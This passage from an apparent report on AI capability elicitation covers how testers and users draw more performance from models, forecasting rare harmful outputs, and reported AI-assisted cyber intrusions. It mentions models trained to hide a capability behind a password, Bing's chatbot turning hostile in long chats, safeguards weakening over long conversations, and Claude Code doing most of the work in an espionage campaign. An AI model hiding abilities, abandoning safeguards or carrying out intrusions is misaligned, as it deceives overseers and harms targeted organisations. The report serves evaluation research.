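| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Anthropic adjusted these figures for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the difference is between novices and people with a moderate grasp of the task, and deep expertise adds little more. Each expert prompt also led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for each novice prompt.

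A novice who gets a working spreadsheet macro and closes the window may leave no evidence of success, so the true rate is probably well above 15%. The gap between novices and others may also be partly an artefact. Claude considered what users had asked it to check when it rated their expertise, and passing tests counted towards verified success. A user who asked for tests could therefore score higher on both expertise and success, even if the program worked no better. The figures for partial success are less affected because they don't require firm evidence. But they come from the same transcripts, and a user whom Claude keeps correcting will tend to look both less expert and less successful.

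A software background seemed to matter less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to tell it when they have what they asked for.

Like the trials of students and doctors, these results fit the idea that knowing a subject can help a user catch a model's mistakes. They don't show that teaching a novice more about the subject would double their success rate. People who know a task well may also have better files, clearer goals and more reason to persist, and Anthropic's adjustments don't fully capture any of these differences.

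### Who has checked the figures

The companies own the data and earn more when customers use their products more heavily. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo presents the gap as the problem to work on that year and predicts that the leading company will be the one that turns research into useful products. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that countries making less use of AI risk falling behind.

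OpenAI's token counts may be accurate even if the company has a commercial reason to describe them as intelligence. No outside group appears to have recalculated the sevenfold ratio, and outsiders cannot easily find out what the median users were trying to do.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of its usage records, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, then received the totals and short descriptions of similar cases. They never saw the conversations themselves.

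The Stanford team found that people directed the work, with Claude assisting, in nearly three quarters of conversations, and usually adapted its output before using it. This lends some support to the idea that many people keep control by choice, though the team studied the chat product, not Claude Code. METR's project resembles Anthropic's study of expertise and could provide the closest check on it. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time, but METR had not finished its analysis when Anthropic described the pilot. Neither team has yet confirmed Anthropic's findings on run lengths, new and experienced users, or expertise.

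Even these studies depend on Claude's judgment. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading categories. The samples also excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans, so the pilot can't show whether companies get what they pay for.

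## How testers look for the upper limit

Most customers in these records used a model as it came. Testers looking for its potential capability change whatever they can, sometimes even the model itself. Some of these changes help a lot and some don't help at all, and testers often can't tell which will help until they try them.

### Instructions and hints

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. Testers can describe the task more clearly, add worked examples or ask the model to plan before it acts. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon found in *LabBench* (2026) that a single sentence can matter a lot. Their company, Gamow Labs, gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. (This test is different from the multiple-choice LAB-Bench.) Each of the 20 tasks had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had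 decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra narrowly did best, meeting 40.8% of the criteria.

The researchers then picked five decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task to point Astra to evidence it already had. Astra got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off an unusually strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the cells to die. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. Astra's hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish "a cause from a bystander".

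Gamow Labs concludes that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That seems right for this task, since most of the agents had already thought of the experiment. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and telling a model what to rank first settles much of the decision. They also ran each hinted task only once and didn't rerun the original wording to see whether any decision would have changed by chance. The company offers to produce such tasks for partners, so it has an interest in showing that they are hard but fair.

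An experienced biologist working with Astra might well say something like the hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know to. So the 64% is better evidence of what Astra could do with an expert than of what it could do alone.

### Tools and the scaffold

Tools let a model act or look things up instead of relying on memory, but they don't always help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent an offline library of 476,000 papers and a scaffold that let it delegate work to subagents. On an earlier benchmark, neither addition had made an agent more accurate than a basic one with minimal tools, but they included both in case newer models could make better use of them.

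Changes to a scaffold's memory have had much larger effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried Astra with two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

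| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

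ARC Prize's summary lists the best score under each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those runs used different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, so testers can't assume that a higher score takes more computation.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gains from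 a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra leave little doubt that the effect is real.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, already use the two settings. Elicitation therefore made the test more like ordinary use here, and the adapter score is probably a better guide to what OpenAI's customers could get.

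Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

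### A larger token budget

A model that runs out of tokens fails a task even if it was close to solving it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how often this matters. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's body for testing advanced models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than most published tests allow, and summarised a model's earlier work on the task whenever its memory filled up.

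| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

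Models varied widely around the two large averages. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

The measured gain depends as much on the starting number of tokens as on the final number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests, starting from 1 million tokens, which is near the bottom of the range that published tests use. The table starts from the top of that range, which is why the two results seem to contradict each other.

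Extra tokens help models especially on hacking tasks. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the best models have an 80% chance of success. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. In an earlier study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

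At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10. Testing becomes expensive because testers run many tasks several times each, but an attacker with one target could easily afford a budget that size.

AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. On HealthBench, where models can't check their work this way, they stopped improving within the benchmark's usual token budget.

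### Repeated attempts

Testers can also let a model attempt the same task repeatedly. If it succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if p is 5%, the chance that fifty attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the model has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The model's user would get the right answer 92% of the time only if somebody could always recognise it among the fifty. On average only two or three of the fifty answers would be right, so a user who picked one at random would still have a 5% chance of picking a right one. A hacker who breaks into a computer knows that the attack worked, but a patient given fifty possible diagnoses has no similar way to tell which is right.

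Even a good check may not reliably pick out right answers. If software approved every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones, the first answer it approved would still be right only about half the time, because wrong answers are so much more common.

McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers within each run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved rose by 25 percentage points after the first answer when the models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered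 much of the loss on some tests.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters just as much, because a model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again. A model with an average success rate of 5% might have a 5% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the others. In the second case, fifty attempts at each problem would solve no more problems than one attempt.

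Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has data on this from FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software can check them, so correct answers are easy to recognise. In the official run, Astra had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and solved two.

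Epoch also made further attempts, often with more money or a different scaffold. Across all of them, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports five solved problems. Astra solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and the last two in one of three attempts each. Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each, and none of these 172 attempts succeeded.

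Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If Astra had had a 7% chance on every problem, the same attempts would have solved about a dozen different problems. Most of the variation was between problems, and another attempt made a difference on only a few of them.

Astra found one of the three extra solutions during the official run, but it cost $405, which was over the limit. Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch's software had calculated its spending at a cheaper model's rates and let it continue. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution that counted. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

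By 29 October 2026, other people and models had brought the number of solved problems to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures, so they can show that a solution is possible but not how often a model would find one.

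Trying several models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail at the same things. In LabBench, all five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 60 failed criteria.

### Further training

All of these methods leave the model unchanged, but testers who can alter its weights may also train it on the kind of task they want to measure. In its guidance on elicitation, METR (2024) expects a small amount of training to remove most refusals. Training can also teach a model to follow instructions or use its tools properly. METR is much less sure that testers can fix mistakes in difficult technical reasoning.

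Recent figures that isolate the gain from further training are hard to find. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as originally training it with five to twenty times more computation would have. That figure covers elicitation in general, so it doesn't show how much further training would add to good prompts and tools.

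OpenAI used this method in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, since an attacker could do the same. The trained model still performed worse than o3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. This is useful evidence about the risk of release, unless someone later finds a much better way to train the model.

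### What other teams find

One team's best effort may fall well short of another's, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions reports that outside groups have drawn more hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests had measured. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, calls this difference the "evals gap", according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

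Palisade looked for the upper limit of AI hacking ability by letting outsiders try to reach it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions that admitted teams of AI agents. The agents placed in the top 5% in one and the top 10% in the other, for a total of $7,500 in prize money. They could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour.

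A public contest costs far less than a wet-lab trial and doesn't rely on one group for all the good ideas. But an entrant's ranking depends on who else enters, and organisers can only set tasks that are safe to give to the public, which rules out asking for plans to make a dangerous virus.

Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed because nobody has tried the right problem. After OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said Claude Fable had reproduced about half the results within a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that he used a generic prompt, without internet access. Fable was already public, so by his account anyone with a subscription could have tried. Mowshowitz comments in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the main barrier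 is often asking the right question.

Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI, and there was no controlled comparison. He knew that another model had already solved these problems, which made them much more likely to be solvable than those on an arbitrary list. Two versions of Fable solved none of Epoch's 68 problems within the $300 limit.

### Scores that no user could reproduce

Testers who try many prompts and report the best score can overestimate a model's ability. Suppose they try 20 prompts on a test of 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the scores differ only by independent chance, the best one will be about 59% on average. The prompt that earned it will score about 50% on new questions.

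METR recommends using two sets of tasks. Testers improve the prompts and scaffold on the first set, then measure the result on the second. If the model does much better on the first set, the testers have probably fitted their methods too closely to those tasks.

The guidance still lets testers correct failures on the second set that METR calls spurious. For example, a bug might cut off the instructions, or a model might submit an answer without checking it when it has plenty of tokens left. Testers can fix such a failure and run the task again, or count it as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult concept, the failure still counts. Other failures fall in between, because fixing them would help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Telling an agent to check every step, for instance, may prevent errors on short tasks but use up its tokens on long ones.

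The estimate depends heavily on how testers classify each failure. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method will overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidance, and it described the recommendations as informed guesses. AISI's protocol adds ordinary scientific precautions, such as choosing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping test answers out of the material used for tuning, and recording methods that failed.

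An accurate test score can also be misleading about how well a model will do in practice. The models in AISI's study did far better on Humanity's Last Exam when they got feedback after each answer, but someone with a real question of that kind rarely has an answer key. An attacker trying to break into a computer does get feedback, so allowing repeated attempts with feedback is a realistic way to test for hacking but a poor way to predict the quality of medical advice.

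### When to stop

Testers can't afford to try everything. One sign that they can stop is when extra computation no longer helps. AISI treats any score as a lower bound while performance is still rising, and it is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a model stops progressing to harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak if ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point.

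Researchers disagree about how soon performance levels off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that it does so in every period of model releases it examines. But when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Both findings can be true if newer models level off later, and AISI does find that newer models usually gain more from a large token budget.

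A curve that levels off is also evidence about only one way of running the model. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from extra high to maximum added just 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-3. A tester might reasonably have concluded that Astra was near its limit, but the other harness would have raised its score to 98.6%.

Testers can also use cost to decide when to stop. AISI and the security company Irregular divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget at which it is lowest gives the most successes for the money. An ordinary criminal might spend about that much, but a government with an important target would spend well beyond it.

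AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. It can save a lot of money, but a precise estimate can still come from poor elicitation. More runs with the Standard harness would have measured Astra's 62.7% more precisely without bringing it closer to 98.6%.

Testers can check their methods on an ability they know is there. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. If a method fails this test, testers have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Passing is weaker evidence, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one nobody has thought of. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

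METR has a more practical rule, which is that testers should fix all the spurious failures and then work on the most important causes of the rest. They can stop when they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the top five if new kinds keep appearing. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and ideally have another team try to improve it.

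The second team is the most valuable part of this advice. A team that has spent weeks on one scaffold is poorly placed to see its flaws, and the largest gains in this section came from simple changes. A tester can reasonably stop when performance has levelled off under at least two quite different scaffolds, and when a capable outside team, offered a prize for success, has failed to do much better.

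Even then, the limit the tester has found applies to people with particular skills and resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that ties its elicitation effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model, and asks the developer to specify those resources. A useful report would specify them, for instance by giving the best result that a skilled programmer could get with $10,000 of computation. It would also need a date, since the same $10,000 will buy more tokens next year and someone may have published a better scaffold by then.

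## When users get more than the testers did

Once a model is public, millions of people can try things with it that its testers didn't. Most get less out of it than the testers did, but a few get more. Some build better software around the model or keep a conversation going far longer. Sometimes so many people use the model that something very rare is bound to happen.

### Building around a model

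In early February 2026, an individual, Johan Land, held the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. On a set of puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% for software that Land built around language models, which therefore failed about two fifths less often than GPT-5.2 Pro.

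Land's system tackles each puzzle as text, as pictures and by writing code, which gives it a varied set of candidate answers. A model acting as judge then reads the reasoning behind all the candidates together and picks one. Many systems choose the most common answer instead, but that fails if a model often makes the same mistake. If six of ten candidates share a wrong answer and two are right, a vote will pick the wrong answer, while a judge that compares the reasoning might still pick the right one.

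Land also found that some obvious ways to improve the results made them worse. Detailed prompt templates and repeated refinement both made the candidates more alike. A tester who tried only those could easily have concluded that the models could do no better.

The system cost $38.99 a puzzle, so some of the 18.7-point lead probably comes from spending more. Little of it seems to come from fitting the system to familiar puzzles, since the system scored 76.1% on the public set, which anyone can study, only about three points higher.

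### Amateurs and open problems

Land is a skilled programmer, but people without much expertise in a subject have also gotten more from a model than its testers did. Before GPT-5.4 Pro's release, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research questions that mathematicians have failed to answer. The model solved none of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, and Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, later used the same model to solve one.

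The problem came from Will Brian, a mathematician who had published it as a conjecture with a colleague in 2019. It concerns hypergraphs, which are like networks except that a single link can join more than two points. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to solve it and that an expert would need one to three months. He confirmed the solution and plans to write it up for publication, with Barreto and Price as coauthors if they wish.

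Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Epoch finished its general scaffold only after the first solution, then ran several models on the problem four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, all without guidance from Barreto and Price. These results undercut one reader's objection to Epoch's announcement, which was that people had just hunted for the sequence of prompts that made the model produce an answer. If GPT-5.4 Pro also had about an even chance of solving the problem, a single attempt would have failed about half the time.

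The solution was public by then, so a model with web access might have found it. Three older models failed all four attempts in the same scaffold, which makes that less likely.

Price had another success with Paul Erdős's problem number 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős defined a score for such sets and guessed that the highest score would fall to exactly one as the numbers in the set grew. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt on an idle Monday afternoon, without knowing its history. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

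The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had looked at the problem had "made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula familiar in neighbouring fields. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao have since produced a shorter version. Tao thinks the method may have wider uses but says it is too early to judge its long-term significance.

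Price gave the model only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), so his prompt can't explain the success. He saw that the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised that it mattered and told experts. Someone without a friend like Barreto might have done nothing with the answer, much as many participants in the medical trial saw a correct condition and didn't use it.

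People who work on Erdős problems also have a website where others check their arguments. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Tao challenging a proof on the day another mathematician posted it there, then accepting it after a quick exchange. That proof involved no AI, but an amateur with a proof from a chatbot can use the same website.

### Long conversations

Users can also get more out of a model than testers did by talking to it for longer, though they don't always want what they find. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and let people in more than 169 countries try it, according to its own account, *The new Bing & Edge*. Within days, people published long conversations in which the chatbot became strange or hostile. In one, it told a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft said people were using the chatbot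 in ways it had not fully envisioned.

Microsoft responded by limiting people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* quotes the company's explanation that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. Such a limit keeps users close to the conditions testers can check, but it ends long conversations that were going well.

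Testing long conversations is hard because each reply depends on everything before it. A tester can ask a model 1,000 separate questions fairly easily. To find out how it writes the 200th message in a conversation, the tester has to write or simulate the first 199, and different people would write very different ones.

OpenAI acknowledged a more serious form of the problem in August 2025. It said ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. A model might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide but break OpenAI's rules many messages later, and a test that stopped after the first reply would miss the later failure.

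OpenAI later changed the model. The Decoder reports that the share of responses about suicide meeting the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI says the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. Those are OpenAI's own measurements. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced further updates in May to help the model recognise risk that emerges gradually.

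Even a 95% success rate can leave many failures. If ChatGPT had 100 million conversations, and one in 10,000 were long and difficult in this way, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 failed conversations.

Agents that work alone for long periods raise the same difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work this way, which had recently disproved a conjecture of Erdős. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The early users were in effect a second set of testers, but OpenAI could stop the model quickly only because few people had it and the company was watching them.

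### One in a million

Ordinary users can find something the testers missed even if none of them is especially skilled or patient. Suppose a model behaves in some harmful way once in every million queries. The table shows how likely that behaviour is to appear.

| Queries | Expected number of times | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
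| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model shows a behaviour once in a million queries, a developer who tests 10,000 queries will miss it 99 times out of 100, but ten million queries from the public will produce it about ten times. Testing can also miss much more common problems. If 10,000 queries produce no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million queries.

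Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small test. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that drew a safe reply once may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one, which the researchers call its *elicitation probability*. If two queries both drew safe replies, a test that records only whether each reply was safe would give them the same result, even if one had a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

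The researchers measure the elicitation probability of every query in the test. They assume that the highest values follow a pattern. If only one query in n has a probability above p, then −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers estimate that factor from the ten highest values and use it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls by a third between these two thresholds, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a probability of about 5%. The worst query in 100,000 is then forecast to produce a harmful reply about 13% of the time, even though no query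 in the test had much chance of producing one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from a small sample, and compared them with the results from a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were.

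The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, and low forecasts matter most for safety because they give a developer false comfort. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the extremes, was too low 72% of the time.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any replies. But users can get the same information in many wordings, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that generated replies and searched them for a keyword. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

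The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble the ones people will send later. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker may break this assumption by adapting to the model's replies, and a long conversation like those with Bing would also break it. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

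They think covering the remaining distance takes only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the pattern across a millionfold increase. Still, a developer learns more from a rough forecast that a failure is likely than from a test that found no failures.

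### Reported attacks

Attackers can be skilled, persistent and numerous. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) summarises the claims. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work of the intrusions.

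Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills and expected them to improve, but it wrote that the speed with which attackers had used those skills at scale stood out. The campaign therefore exceeded the company's expectations, though not any particular test score.

The 80–90% figure is the most striking claim and the hardest to interpret, because a model can send thousands of routine commands in the time a person takes to make one decision. It could do 90% of the work while people still did the hardest part. If the operators chose the targets and decided what was worth stealing, an amateur with the same model might have achieved very little. The figure also comes from the company that makes the model.

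*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services and stole complete sets of login details from several organisations. Amazon rated the attackers' own technical ability as low to medium and thought they would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team to do this.

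However, the attackers succeeded only where basic security was poor. Their own notes recorded repeated failures against better-protected systems, and when a plan from the model didn't fit what they found, they struggled to adapt it and moved on to another target. The model made them much faster, but they still lacked expertise. Similarly, novices with models in the laboratory trial seemed to make better progress on cell culture, which was the easier part of the work. Unlike those novices, an attacker can choose to do only the easy part.

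Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its study of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It argues that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they get a model to carry out and connect the steps of an attack, rather than in technical skill. In a later report quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

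The Amazon case fits the first claim better than the second. The attackers ran a very large campaign, but AWS could still tell they were unskilled from what happened when something went wrong. An investigator who saw only the AI-written tools might have assumed a well-funded team had built them.

### Attempts that nobody reports

All these cases became public because something worked, and as Tao warned, the successes are the ones that go viral. Measuring how often AI succeeds requires counting the failures too, which mathematicians have begun to do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI. Only 1% to 2% had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

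Newer models have probably raised the success rate, but we still can't work it out from the successes alone. Price told Scientific American that he sometimes gives Erdős problems to the model to see what it comes up with. Without knowing how many he had tried, we can't tell whether problem 1196 was a lucky success after hundreds of failures or a fairly typical result.

Even successes can differ from what headlines suggest. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using ChatGPT to look for forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. They found full solutions to nine and partial solutions to 11 more. The work is valuable, but these solutions already existed, so it is evidence that the model can search well, not that it can produce new proofs.

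Records of misuse are even less complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Anthropic said the 832 accounts were only some of those it had banned, chosen because it had enough detail to study them. People who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up are probably missing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use others. The sample may therefore leave out both the least and the most capable people.

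The Amazon case involves another kind of selection. Investigators learned so much because the attackers had left their plans, stolen data and tools on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers might have achieved just as much without anyone writing about them. Published reports can therefore undercount cases and still make success look more common than it is.

A Thai case illustrates how rarely failed attempts become public. According to Thai Examiner's *Self taught Thai hacker learned the trade to access police data systems* (2026), police say a 26-year-old who left school after sixth grade spent months learning to hack from AI chatbots so he could delete five warrants for his arrest. He couldn't get into the police systems. Police allege that he then took game and phone credit without paying from a less secure website that sold it. The company complained, which led to his arrest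 in July 2026. If he had given up after failing to get into the police systems, the public would probably never have heard of him.

It is also unclear how much the chatbots taught him. Police describe them as his teachers, but a determined person with months to spare can learn a good deal from ordinary websites and videos. Nobody can know what he would have learned without the chatbots, and his account reached the public through the police. There is a similar doubt about how much Land himself contributed to his system, which would not have existed without his design but depended on models he didn't make.

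A verified success raises the lower bound on potential capability, however many failures came before it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls recent AI discoveries in mathematics an "existence proof" that leaves several other questions open.

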